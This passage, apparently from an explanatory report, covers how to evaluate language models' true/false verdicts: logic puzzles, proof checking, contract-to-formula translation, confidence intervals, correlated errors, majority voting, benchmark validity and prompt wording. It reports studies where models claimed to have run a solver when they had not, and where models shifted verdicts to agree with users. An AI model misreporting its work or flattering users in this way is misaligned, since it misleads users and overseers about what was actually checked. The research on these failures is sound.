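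The figure for 50 variables is much weaker evidence than the one for 25. Only about 20% of GPT-5's runs finished in time, so Zhang and colleagues left the result out of their graph. They don't explain how they scored unfinished runs, but the 0.35 must describe finished runs only, because counting the rest as wrong would have capped pairwise accuracy at about 0.20. If 20% of the runs finished, at most 14 of the 70 pairs can have had both verdicts, and 0.35 of 14 is about five pairs. Five out of 14 is statistically compatible with a true rate between about 16% and 61%, which includes the 25% expected from guessing.

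For someone who needs an answer within the time limit, the relevant figure is five pairs out of 70, or only 7%. But the missing runs don't show that GPT-5's reasoning was wrong, and it might have solved many of those formulas with more time. The formulas it did finish may also have been unusually easy, or ones where it stopped reasoning early and guessed. The drop from 0.79 to 0.35 therefore reflects a shortage of time and possibly a loss of accuracy, and nobody can separate the two from these figures.

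Formulas with only two parts per condition, like the ones about the party, are much easier for a solver. GPT-5 still did well on these at 50 variables, while Claude Opus 4 failed on nearly all pairs with more than 10 variables because it kept answering "satisfiable".

Zhang and colleagues also rewrote the three-part formulas as other puzzles with the same answer. In one, the task is to choose a limited number of points in a network so that every connection touches a chosen point. On this puzzle, GPT-5's pairwise accuracy at 25 variables dropped to about 0.27, from 0.79 on the formulas. Across all models, the verdict on a formula matched the verdict on its network version 75.3% of the time and the verdict on its packing version 80.2% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign of stable decision rules. It may be, but the rule could simply be to answer yes, since a model that called everything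 satisfiable would agree with itself 100% of the time.

GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and is the strongest model in the study, so the results are weak evidence about the much stronger models released since. The study tested only models working without tools. A model that can run code could pass the formula to the same solver that supplied the labels.

### Why a proof is worth more than a verdict

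Some models struggle with puzzles like these, while others prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. This is partly because the theorem provers are newer and have far more computing time, but the two tasks also differ in what happens to wrong answers.

Take a model that calls a formula satisfiable and lists a value for each variable. Anyone can check the list by going through the conditions one at a time. It is also very hard to be right by luck, because a random assignment meets a three-part condition with probability 7/8 and meets 100 of them with a probability of roughly

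$$\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{100} \approx 0.0000016.$$

If half the formulas are satisfiable, a guess of "satisfiable" is right half the time, so the answer alone doesn't show whether it is correct. An assignment that makes the formula true does show this, and a program can check it. The evidence for "unsatisfiable" has to be a proof that every assignment fails, which can be long, although a program can check that too. Similarly, a proof can show that a formula is valid, and a counterexample can show that it isn't.

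Checking proofs also lets us discard failed attempts. If a model finds a correct proof in 5% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the probability that it finds at least one in 100 attempts is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%. A proof checker will then identify the correct proof. Asking the model 100 times for a verdict without a proof only shows which verdict it gives most often.

OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026 is an example of this selection. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with results on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the release covers about 9% of them. That is an extraordinary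 achievement in mathematics, but a model taking a true/false test would have had to give a verdict on all 4,000.

Someone still has to check the proofs. The program Lean can check a proof no matter who wrote it, accepting it only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, but the proof must be in Lean's own formal language. If it is in ordinary mathematical prose, readers have to follow the argument themselves. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) quotes mathematicians advising OpenAI, who called the publication "the beginning, not the completion".

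OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The share of manuscripts with errors is therefore at least 0.4%, since this counts only those found within a day. Lean would not have accepted a proof containing such an error. Because the manuscripts build on each other, one undetected mistake can invalidate several.

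Finding the idea of a proof and writing every step correctly are separate skills. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested 24 models on writing and checking proofs in a very simple formal language. Models with similar scores on ordinary mathematics problems could still differ widely on these tasks. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.6% and 91% on one popular mathematics test, but 35% and 94% on a basic proof-writing task.

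Arkoudas and Batzoglou adapted their checker to overlook small slips of notation and find the first real error. Leading models often had a good plan for the proof but carried it out badly. They also often wrote invalid steps that they correctly rejected when asked about them separately. We therefore can't infer from a model's verdict on a single step whether it will avoid that mistake in a long argument.

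### From ordinary language to formulas

The result from a solver or proof checker is reliable only if the formula it receives matches the intended meaning. "Every guest did not bring wine" can mean that no guest brought wine or that not all of them did. If Ana brought a bottle and Ben didn't, the sentence is false on the first reading and true on the second. A solver can evaluate either formula correctly, but it can't determine which one the speaker meant. Similarly, Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to check that this statement matches the theorem in the paper.

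*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen et al., 2026) studied this problem with real confidentiality agreements. Each of its 610 examples pairs a contract passage $P$ with a statement $H$. $H$ follows from $P$ if "$P$ and not $H$" is unsatisfiable, contradicts $P$ if "$P$ and $H$" is unsatisfiable, and is otherwise neutral.

Five models judged the examples directly. They also translated the examples into first-order logic and gave a second verdict based on the formulas. Running Z3 on the same translations produced a third.

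| | Direct verdict | Model's verdict on the formulas | Z3's verdict on the formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Always choosing the most common label would score 48%. Z3 scores lower than the model in every row, although it makes no logical mistakes, so most of its errors must come from the formulas. 23.6% of DeepSeek's translations still produced no valid result after three repair attempts, and these count as errors. Excluding them, Z3's accuracy on DeepSeek's formulas would be about 59%.

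Claude's row in the table is doubtful. All its translations ran, but the study's breakdown of Z3's errors on them adds up to only 12% of the examples, not the 25.5% that the table implies. If the breakdown is right, Z3 scored 88% and was more accurate than Claude's own verdicts.

When the models judged directly, their most common mistake was usually to decide that a neutral statement followed from the passage. For example, one passage allows the recipient to use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". Most readers would infer that the recipient may not use it for purposes other than those stated in the agreement, but only by assuming that the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. The models tended to make such assumptions without mentioning them. Z3 can't add assumptions, so it returns "neutral" if the translation leaves this one out.

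Translations can also add content that isn't in the text. One translation of a clause about returning materials on request added rules about permissions and about obligations that survive the end of the contract. Z3 uses such additions as premises like any others.

Wang and colleagues also found that models reported results the solver did not give. The prompt asked the models to run the solver and report its classification, but they often reasoned informally and presented the outcome as if they had run it. This happened in 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B and 52.5% for Qwen, or 28.6% for Qwen excluding unusable translations. A user who sees formulas followed by a verdict may reasonably believe a solver produced it, and the only safeguard is to run the solver and read its output.

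The labels are less certain here than in tests with generated formulas. The researchers relabelled existing examples by the strict logical definition, and 71 that had been labelled as following from the contract became neutral. Two annotators agreed on 81% of the labels, and a logician settled the rest. The annotators disagreed mostly about whether a statement followed or was neutral, the same distinction that gave the models the most trouble. Even trained people often can't tell whether a contract implies a statement or leaves it open, so some of the errors in the table reflect disagreement about what the English means.

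## What does a high score on a small test set show about reliability at scale?

Suppose a model judges 48 of 50 hand-written statements correctly, and a company wants to run it on a million. The 96% score suggests 40,000 errors, but the number could plausibly be anywhere from about 11,000 to 135,000, because the model might have judged 44 or all 50 correctly on a different set of 50. Even that range assumes that the 50 statements resemble the million and that the model had not seen them before.

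### How much 50 statements can show

The range comes from a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true accuracy in about 95% of samples. If a model gets a share $\hat p$ of $n$ statements right, the textbook formula is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

For 48 out of 50 this gives 91% to 101%, which is impossible at the upper end. For 50 out of 50 it gives 100% to 100%, as if 50 correct verdicts proved that the model never makes a mistake. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tried the formula on simulated tests whose true accuracy they knew. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which for $x$ correct verdicts out of $n$ is

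$$\frac{1}{n+z^2}\left[x + \frac{z^2}{2} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{x(n-x)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4}}\,\right], \qquad z = 1.96.$$

The extra terms centre the interval as if the test had about four more statements, half judged correctly and half wrongly. This puts the centre slightly below a high score. The terms also prevent the interval from having zero width.

| Correct verdicts | Score | 95% Wilson interval |
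|---|---|---|
| 48 of 50 | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| 96 of 100 | 96% | 90% to 98% |
| 960 of 1,000 | 96% | 94.6% to 97.0% |
| 9,600 of 10,000 | 96% | 95.6% to 96.4% |

Small tests are also poor at ranking models. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave 14 models 25 hard mechanics problems, and seven of the models solved between 22 and 25. The confidence interval for a score of 23 out of 25 runs from 75% to 98%, so the problems cannot distinguish between those seven models, as Yang and Wang point out. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 90% and 95% accuracy, a test needs about 430 statements per model, by the kind of approximation used in *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models.

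A perfect score needs its own calculation. If the true error rate is $e$, a model gets through $n$ independent statements without an error with probability $(1-e)^n$. The highest rate that still gives it a 5% chance of doing so is

$$e = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Statements judged without an error | Error rate not yet ruled out | Errors per million at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |
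| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to tests for harmful outputs and finds that passing all 520 prompts in a test is very weak evidence about rare failures. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of passing all 520, and one that fails once in 2,000 has a 77% chance.

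Good models can also fail a test that requires a perfect score. A model with an error rate of 0.05%, half the permitted 0.1%, has only a 22% chance of judging 3,000 statements without an error. A longer test can allow a few mistakes. One error in about 4,700 statements, or two in about 6,300, supports the same claim as none in 3,000.

### Statements that share a template

These calculations assume that each statement provides independent evidence. Suppose a program fills the template "A litre of … weighs more than a litre of …" with 100 pairs of liquids. A model that confuses the direction of the comparison may get dozens wrong, and one that doesn't may get them all right. The hundredth statement then provides very little evidence beyond what the first provided.

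Survey statisticians have a formula for this, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, applies to language models. If each template supplies $m$ statements and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results for two statements from the same template, the sample is worth its size divided by the design effect,

$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(m-1).$$

A test set of 3,000 statements might contain 100 from each of 30 templates. If the correlation within each template is $\rho = 0.5$, the design effect is 50.5, so the set is about as informative as 59 independent statements. Even with $\rho = 0.05$, it is only as informative as about 500.

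Yang and Wang's results show how strongly errors can cluster. Besides the 25 problems, they wrote 30 impossible ones, six from each of five families, that a model should reject. Three recent models failed to do so in 12 of 90 attempts. At least eight of those failures came from a single family, about a beam resting on a bed that can push up but not pull down. The failure rate was at least 44% in that family and at most 6% in the other four combined. The overall rate of 13% therefore depends heavily on how many beam problems the researchers included.

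*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which measure this kind of dependence and widen the interval to account for it. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models play strategic games, allowing for shared prompts and games made the intervals a median of 4.1 times wider. Because interval width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, that widening is equivalent to losing about 94% of the data.

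The correction is unreliable when there are few groups, and *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50. It fails completely when a model gets a perfect score, because the results then contain no information about whether its errors would have clustered. The only protection is to build the test from many different templates.

### When false statements are rare

Most tests contain roughly equal numbers of true and false statements, but a collection that someone wants to check, such as an encyclopedia, may be nearly all true. Suppose 1% of a million statements are false and the model judges 98% of each kind correctly. It would flag 9,800 false statements as false, but also 19,800 true ones, so about two-thirds of the statements it flagged would be true.

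| | Verdict "true" | Verdict "false" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements | 970,200 | 19,800 | 990,000 |
| False statements | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 9,800 of the 29,600 "false" verdicts are right, or 33%. This share is the model's precision. If $\pi$ is the share of false statements and $a_F$ and $a_T$ are the accuracies on false and true ones, it equals

$$\frac{\pi a_F}{\pi a_F + (1-\pi)(1-a_T)}.$$

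On a balanced test, the same model would have a precision of 98%. Its precision is lower here only because true statements outnumber false ones 99 to 1, which gives it more chances to mistake a true statement for a false one.

Whether 33% precision is acceptable depends on what happens to the flagged statements. If the company deletes them automatically, it loses about two true statements for every false one it removes. If editors check them, they have 29,600 statements to read instead of a million, and the model misses only 200 false ones. Overall accuracy is a bad guide here, since a program that always answers "true" scores 99% without finding any false statements. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) recommends looking at both precision and recall, which here is the share of false statements the model finds (98%).

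To reach a precision of 90%, the model would have to flag only about 0.11% of the true statements. Demonstrating this takes roughly 2,700 true statements without an error. Recall is harder to measure, because a random sample of 3,000 contains only about 30 false statements. Anglin calculates that an observed recall of 88% has an interval from 84% to 91% with 300 cases, but from 72% to almost 96% with 30.

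### Running the same statement again

Two very different models can both score 80%. One judges the same 80% of statements correctly on every run and the rest wrongly. The other has an 80% chance of being right each time, whatever the statement. A single run cannot distinguish them. Over ten runs, the first model gets 80% of the statements right every time, while the second gets only $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, right every time.

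The difference also determines what repetition can teach us about new statements. Let $p_i$ be the chance that the model judges statement $i$ correctly. If $n$ independent statements each get $K$ runs, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\operatorname{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\operatorname{mean}\big(p_i(1-p_i)\big)}{K}\right].$$

For the model with fixed errors, the first term is 0.16 and the second is 0, so ten runs on the same 50 statements give no more information about the remaining million than one run does. For the other model, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.16, so ten runs on 50 statements are as informative as one run on 500. Real models fall between these two, so it is a mistake to count 500 verdicts on 50 statements as a sample of 500.

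*New Report* (February 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. More runs can make the estimate of benchmark accuracy as precise as needed, but generalized accuracy stays uncertain because the test contains only some of the possible questions. In NIST's data, models averaged about 83% both on reading simple tables and on judging whether arguments were valid, but their results on a given question varied more from run to run for the arguments.

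The errors were closer to fixed in Cicek and colleagues' tests on business hypotheses. GPT-5 mini's accuracy was 80%, and it was right on all ten runs for 72.9% of the hypotheses, far more than the 11% expected if each answer had an independent 80% chance of being right. Many of the errors also persisted across models. The correlation between the scores of GPT-3.5 in 2024 and GPT-5 mini in 2025 on the same hypotheses was 0.77.

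A model's answers can agree closely from run to run even when many of them are wrong. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning, separates the cases a model gets right every time from those it gets wrong every time.

Models also differ in how consistently they succeed on longer tasks. In *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026), the best of 11 models passed 69% of audit tasks on a single attempt and 44% on all eight. With an independent 69% chance of passing each task on every attempt, it would have passed only about 5% on all eight. *CausalDS* (2026) gave three models 45 data-analysis tasks ten times each. GPT-6 Astra's success hardly depended on the number of attempts, while GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 35B often succeeded on one attempt at a task and failed on another.

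Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains that if a model always fails on the same tasks, users can learn not to give it those tasks, but they can't do this if it fails on different tasks each time. The researchers recommend running each task several times (they used five). They found that reliability improved only slightly between early 2024 and late 2025, while accuracy rose steadily. They studied models acting as agents, so the trend may not hold for one-word verdicts.

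### A study of flipped verdicts

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how often a model reverses itself when it repeats a judgement. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, both small and now old, chose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions. Each model judged each pair 50 times. These were judgements of quality, so most had no true or false answer.

The flip rate is the share of runs that depart from a model's most common verdict on a pair. It averaged 13.6%, but few questions were close to that average. The medians were only 4% and 6%, each model exceeded 20% on eight questions, and one question reached 56%. A rate above 50% is possible because a tie counted as a third verdict. Verdicts on factual questions were generally stable, and most flips occurred in coding, writing and reasoning.

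Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the average flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. One question still had a flip rate of 50%.

Yagubyan also calculated how many runs a majority vote needs to match the verdict of all 50 runs. A single run matched it 86.6% of the time. Three runs were enough for 90% and 11 for 95%. On the 15 least stable questions, reaching 90% took 15 runs, and even 50 were not enough for 95%.

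The study used pairs of answers that were nearly equal in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Frequent flips are unsurprising for such close pairs, and they don't show that a model would change its verdict on whether ice floats. The order of the answers also changed at random between runs, so some flips may reflect a preference for the first or second position. The 11 runs reproduce the model's usual verdict, which may be wrong.

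### What a majority vote can repair

Majority voting over repeated runs works very well on errors that vary from run to run. If a model has an 80% chance of judging a statement correctly and the runs are independent, a majority of 11 is right 98.8% of the time. If the chance is 40%, the majority is right only 25% of the time, because voting favours whichever verdict the model gives more often.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, show how far voting can go under good conditions. Their system solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. It asked a model for one move at a time, discarded suspicious replies (such as badly formatted ones), and repeated the request until one move had $k$ more votes than any other. With two candidate moves, the correct one wins with probability

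$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k},$$

where $p$ is the chance that a single reply is correct. If $p$ is 0.99, a lead of four votes reduces the error rate from one in 100 to about one in 100 million.

That is reliability at scale, but the method works only if, at every step, the correct answer is likely and no wrong answer is more likely. A puzzle with a known strategy can meet that condition, but a million statements on different subjects almost certainly include some that the model usually misjudges. For 17.9% of Cicek and colleagues' hypotheses, GPT-5 mini was right on three runs or fewer, so a majority vote would get them all wrong. Voting could therefore have raised its accuracy from 80% to 82.1% at most.

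Voting also works especially poorly for true/false verdicts. When a question has many possible wrong answers, the errors may be scattered, and the right answer can win with 40% of the votes. With only two labels, every error is a vote for the same wrong label, so the right one needs more than half.

Reasoning can make a model's wrong answers more alike, even when there are more options. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. On a four-option science test, the chance that two wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter model matched rose from 65% to 77% with reasoning. Reasoning still helped overall, cutting the share of problems that the models got right less than half the time from 37% to 14%. The paper also tested giving more weight to confident answers, but none of the 280 combinations of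 voting method, dataset and model did significantly better than a plain majority vote.

Asking several different models helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Part of the vote's shortfall may also come from including weaker models. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 programs guessing at random among four options would reach 98.7%, so the figure is weak support for the study's conclusion that the models collectively know the answers.

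Choosing models from different companies may not make their errors independent either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when models acted as judges, their errors were about as correlated between companies as within them. Ten models that agree on a verdict may provide little more evidence than two or three.

### Leaked, unrepresentative and hand-picked statements

A larger test set doesn't help if its items are unrepresentative. Kaur lists three requirements for generalising from a test. The test needs enough items, the items must resemble those the model will be given in use, and success must carry over to items outside the test.

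Leaks violate the last of these. Once a test is online, its statements and labels can end up in the training data of later models, which may memorise the answers. If a model has memorised a share $\ell$ of the statements and has an error rate $e$ on new ones, its error rate on the test is $(1-\ell)e$. With half the test memorised, a true error rate of 4% is measured as 2%. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (2026) reports one response, a programme that NIST started in July 2026 to test models on datasets their developers cannot see. A simpler precaution is to write new statements of the same kind and check whether the score falls.

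Unrepresentative statements can raise or lower a score. Suppose a model is 99% accurate on plain statements and 80% accurate on negated ones. It scores 97.1% on a test in which a tenth of the statements are negated, but only 89.5% on a collection in which half are. Length and complexity matter in the same way, as the falling scores on larger logical formulas showed. A confidence interval doesn't account for these differences, so even a very precise score from 100,000 simple statements doesn't measure accuracy on complicated ones.

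Sets picked because models fail on them, such as the impossible requests described earlier, understate ability even if the errors are random. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of misjudging each statement, and researchers keep only the statements it got wrong on one run. Its score on that set is 0%, but on a second run it would be about 80%. Even when errors repeat across runs, their share of the set does not show how common they are elsewhere. Such sets are useful for finding weaknesses and for checking whether a new model still has them.

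Testers can make a test hard without this distortion. Yang and Wang selected the hardest tenth of one set of mechanics problems without using any model's answers to measure difficulty, and they fixed each evaluation set before running the models.

### Do benchmark scores predict anything else?

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested whether models that do well on common-sense benchmarks also do well on other tasks that need common sense. They used 23 openly downloadable models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, from six families: Llama 3, Gemma 2, Pythia, OPT, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral.

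The four benchmarks were WinoGrande (what a pronoun or blank refers to), HellaSwag (what happens next), Social IQA (how people react) and Physical IQA (how to use objects). The study included existing revisions of all four, which removed flaws by rewording questions in two benchmarks and filtering out bad questions in the other two. It also measured general ability with three control tests, which covered grammar, science, and mathematics or logic. All scores came from the probabilities that models assigned to the answer options.

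The researchers first compared how the benchmarks ranked the models, and three of the revisions gave much the same rankings as the originals. The exception was WinoWhat, a reworded WinoGrande that Gevers and Daelemans had helped to create, and it was no better at predicting other results. WinoGrande's ranking correlated at 0.88 with the ranking on a false-belief task, while WinoWhat's correlated at only 0.35. Cleaning up a benchmark may well make its labels more accurate, but here it did not make its scores more useful for prediction.

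The next step was to predict the scores of one family of models from the other five families. One prediction used only model size and the control tests, and others added the common-sense scores. The table gives the $R^2$ of the best prediction that used common-sense scores. $R^2$ is 1 for a perfect prediction, 0 for one no better than assuming every model gets the average score, and negative for a worse one.

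| Task | Items | Subject | Prediction of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | 192 | what someone wrongly believes | $R^2 = 0.48$ |
| TRIP | 100 | whether a sequence of physical events makes sense | $R^2 = 0.45$ |
| Presupposition | 201 | what a sentence takes for granted | $R^2 = 0.24$ |
| TimeDial | 60 | times and durations in conversations | above 0 |
| Implicature | 121 | what a speaker implies | not above 0 |
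| Indirect Requests | 64 | whether a remark is a request | not above 0 |
| CEI | 31 | what a speaker feels | below 0 |
| SARC7 | 100 | sarcasm | below 0 |

Implicature and Indirect Requests became somewhat predictable when the researchers used macro F1 instead of accuracy. The benchmarks greatly improved the predictions for False Beliefs and TRIP, where $R^2$ would have been about −0.28 and 0.04, respectively, without them.

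A company that chose a model by its benchmark score would often choose badly. The top three models on a benchmark and the top three on a task typically shared at most about one model, and a model's rank differed by six places on average between the two. Overall, benchmarks correlated less strongly with tasks from their own area than with tasks from other areas, the opposite of what one would expect, although the physical benchmarks came closest to the expected pattern.

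It is less clear whether the benchmarks measure common sense or just general ability. None of the correlations remained statistically significant after controlling for model size, model family and the control tests together. But with 23 models and so many controls, the analysis could easily miss a real relationship.

Some of the weak results may come from the small tasks. On CEI's 31 items, a model's score has a standard error of up to 9 percentage points, enough to make any ranking of the models unreliable. Small size can't explain all the weak results, since Implicature has more items than TRIP and was much harder to predict. The models are a more serious limitation, because they come from older families, some are very weak, and the study scored them without letting them reason. The results therefore don't measure how well today's benchmarks predict the behaviour of today's leading models.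 They do show that such predictions need evidence, even when a benchmark and a task seem to require the same knowledge.

### A test that could support a claim

Suppose a publisher has a million short statements for school science exercises, written by thousands of contributors, and about 1% are false. The publisher wants a model to flag the false ones for editors to check, and will print the rest. It needs the model to catch at least 95% of the false statements and to flag fewer than 1% of the true ones. The publisher would then print at most 500 of the 10,000 false statements, and editors would check fewer than 9,900 true ones unnecessarily.

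1. Before the test, the publisher writes down these two limits, the model version, the prompt and the settings, and uses the same ones in production.
2. It draws 3,000 statements at random from the million. About 2,970 will be true and 30 false. If a program had generated the collection from 600 templates with a correlation of 0.1, the publisher would need nine statements from each, or 5,400, for the same precision.
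3. It adds 300 false statements from its record of past corrections, each on a different point. Finding that many by random sampling would mean labelling about 30,000 statements. These are mistakes that contributors really made, but only ones that editors noticed, so the 30 from the random sample serve as a rough check. The corrected versions turn the 300 into minimal pairs, which show whether the model responds to the detail that matters.
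4. Two specialists label every statement independently, without seeing the model's verdicts, and a third settles disagreements. This is worth the expense because a 1% rate of wrong labels could use up the entire allowance for false alarms.
5. The publisher keeps the statements offline and writes or draws new ones for the next test.
6. The model judges each statement five times. If the publisher will use a majority of five in production, that majority counts as one verdict. It must not count the runs as five separate statements. It lists the statements that the model gets wrong all five times separately, because more votes won't fix them.
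7. The model passes if it misses no more than 8 of the 300 false statements and flags no more than 20 of the 2,970 true ones. The upper 95% limits are then about 4.8% for misses and 0.98% for false alarms. A model that really misses 2% of false statements has about an 85% chance of meeting the first limit.
8. After launch, editors check a random sample of the statements that the model has passed. If the original assumptions were right, no more than about 0.05% of these are false, and 6,000 without a single false one would confirm it directly. If the publisher changes the model or starts collecting a different kind of statement, it has to repeat the test.

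## How do prompt wording and role-play change the verdict?

The publisher in the last example settles on its prompt before the test because the words around a statement can change a model's verdict. The change is sometimes an error, but sometimes it is right because the new wording changes the question and its correct answer. The false statement "A stone ten times as heavy as another falls ten times as fast" can serve as an example.

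| Prompt | What it asks about | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is this true? | stones | no |
| Is this true in the real world? | stones | no |
| I believe this. Is it true? | stones | no |
| You are a physicist. Is this true? | stones | no |
| I believe this. Do I believe it? | the user | yes |
| Answer as Aristotle. Is this true? | Aristotle's physics | yes |

The first four prompts should all get the same verdict. A model asked to answer as Aristotle can say "yes" without making a mistake about physics, because Aristotle taught that heavier things fall faster in proportion to their weight. The words "in the real world" add nothing to a claim about falling objects, but they matter for "Harry Potter went to Hogwarts", which is true in the novels and false outside them.

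*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) sets out three requirements for roles. An expert role should never make a model worse at that expert's subject. An irrelevant detail, such as a name or a favourite colour, should not change the results. A relevant detail, such as the character's level of education, should move the results in the expected direction. By the third requirement, a model that plays an uneducated person ought to get more questions wrong, which fits the role but doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a statement is true.

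The user's own belief is a harder case, because it can be evidence. Suppose a user believes 80% of the true statements on some subject and 20% of the false ones. If a model has no information about a statement and gives it a probability of 0.5, learning that the user believes it should raise that to 0.8. If the model starts at 0.01, as it should for the falling stones, the new probability is only

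$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.8}{0.01 \times 0.8 + 0.99 \times 0.2} \approx 0.04.$$

A user's belief can therefore reasonably change an uncertain verdict but not a well-founded one. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) distinguish treating an opinion as evidence from flattering the user by comparing three prompts: one with no opinion, one with the opinion of an unnamed third party, and one with the same opinion from the user. If nothing suggests that the user is better informed than the third party, any additional shift towards the opinion when the user holds it is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. They found such shifts in several models, on questions without settled answers, such as how a negotiation will end.

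### Five wordings of 885 statements

An early test of this kind came from research on fiction. Khatun and Brown (2024), in *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation*, wanted to know whether models could keep the facts of an imaginary world steady. They put 885 statements to nine models that were current in late 2023, including Mistral 7B, Llama 2 and GPT-4. The statements covered facts, conspiracy theories, controversies, misconceptions, stereotypes and fiction, and each model got every statement in five wordings. Slightly shortened, these were:

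- Is this true?
- Is this true in the real world?
- As someone who prefers well-reasoned arguments, do you think it is true?
- I believe it is true. Am I right?
- I believe it is false. Am I right?

The first four should get the same answer and the last one the opposite, but no model managed this throughout. Mistral 7B confirmed a claim about Canadian butter when asked whether it was true, but denied it when the user said they believed it. GPT-3 agreed both with a user who thought affirmative action in schools was necessary and with one who thought it wasn't. GPT-4 was correct both times about the legend that Soviet engineers had drilled a hole to Hell, but it gave a direct "yes" to the user who doubted the story and a long, cautious reply to the one who believed it. The most consistent model was Zephyr 7B, one of the smallest, followed by GPT-4 Turbo.

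All nine models are now obsolete, and the results are imprecise because Khatun and Brown read the replies themselves and described trends without giving error rates. They also ignored whether the statements were true, so a model that endorsed the same conspiracy theory in every wording would have counted as consistent. The last two wordings are still useful as a pair because a model that always agrees with the user gets exactly one of them wrong, much as a model that always answers "true" gets one member of every minimal pair wrong.

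### "I believe that …"

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, asked models about true and false statements in several ways, and found that the models judged false statements slightly more accurately when the user claimed to believe them. When asked directly, the models judged 74.5% of the false statements correctly on average. When asked "I believe that p. Is it true that p?", with a false statement in place of p, they judged 77.4% correctly. The study is often taken to show nearly the opposite, that models accept false statements more readily when users claim to believe them.

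Accuracy dropped to 54.4% when the question was instead "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" The correct answer is yes, because the user has just said so, but the models often replied that p was false.

The journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 and covers 24 models and 13,000 questions. The publisher's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives these averages:

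| | Older models | GPT-4o (May 2024) and later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on true statements | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy on false statements | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| Reduction for false beliefs, "I believe that …" | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Reduction for false beliefs, "Mary believes that …" | 15.5% | 1.6% |

The last two rows compare how often models acknowledged a false belief with how often they acknowledged a true one. Newer models almost always recognised that Mary can believe something false, so they can distinguish belief from truth. But they mostly failed to apply this distinction to the user, and corrected the user's mistake instead of answering the question. That may be a reasonable guess at what the user wants, since few people need to be told what they believe. But a psychiatrist who describes a patient's delusion needs a program that can record it without arguing. These failures are not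 evidence that a model misjudges p itself.

More recent evidence shows that users' opinions do pull models towards wrong answers. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, asked 14 openly downloadable models roughly 42,600 short factual questions with no user opinion, a correct one or an incorrect one. They phrased the opinions in 21 ways. Every model was most accurate when the user suggested the right answer and least accurate when the user suggested a wrong one. Larger models adopted wrong suggestions less often.

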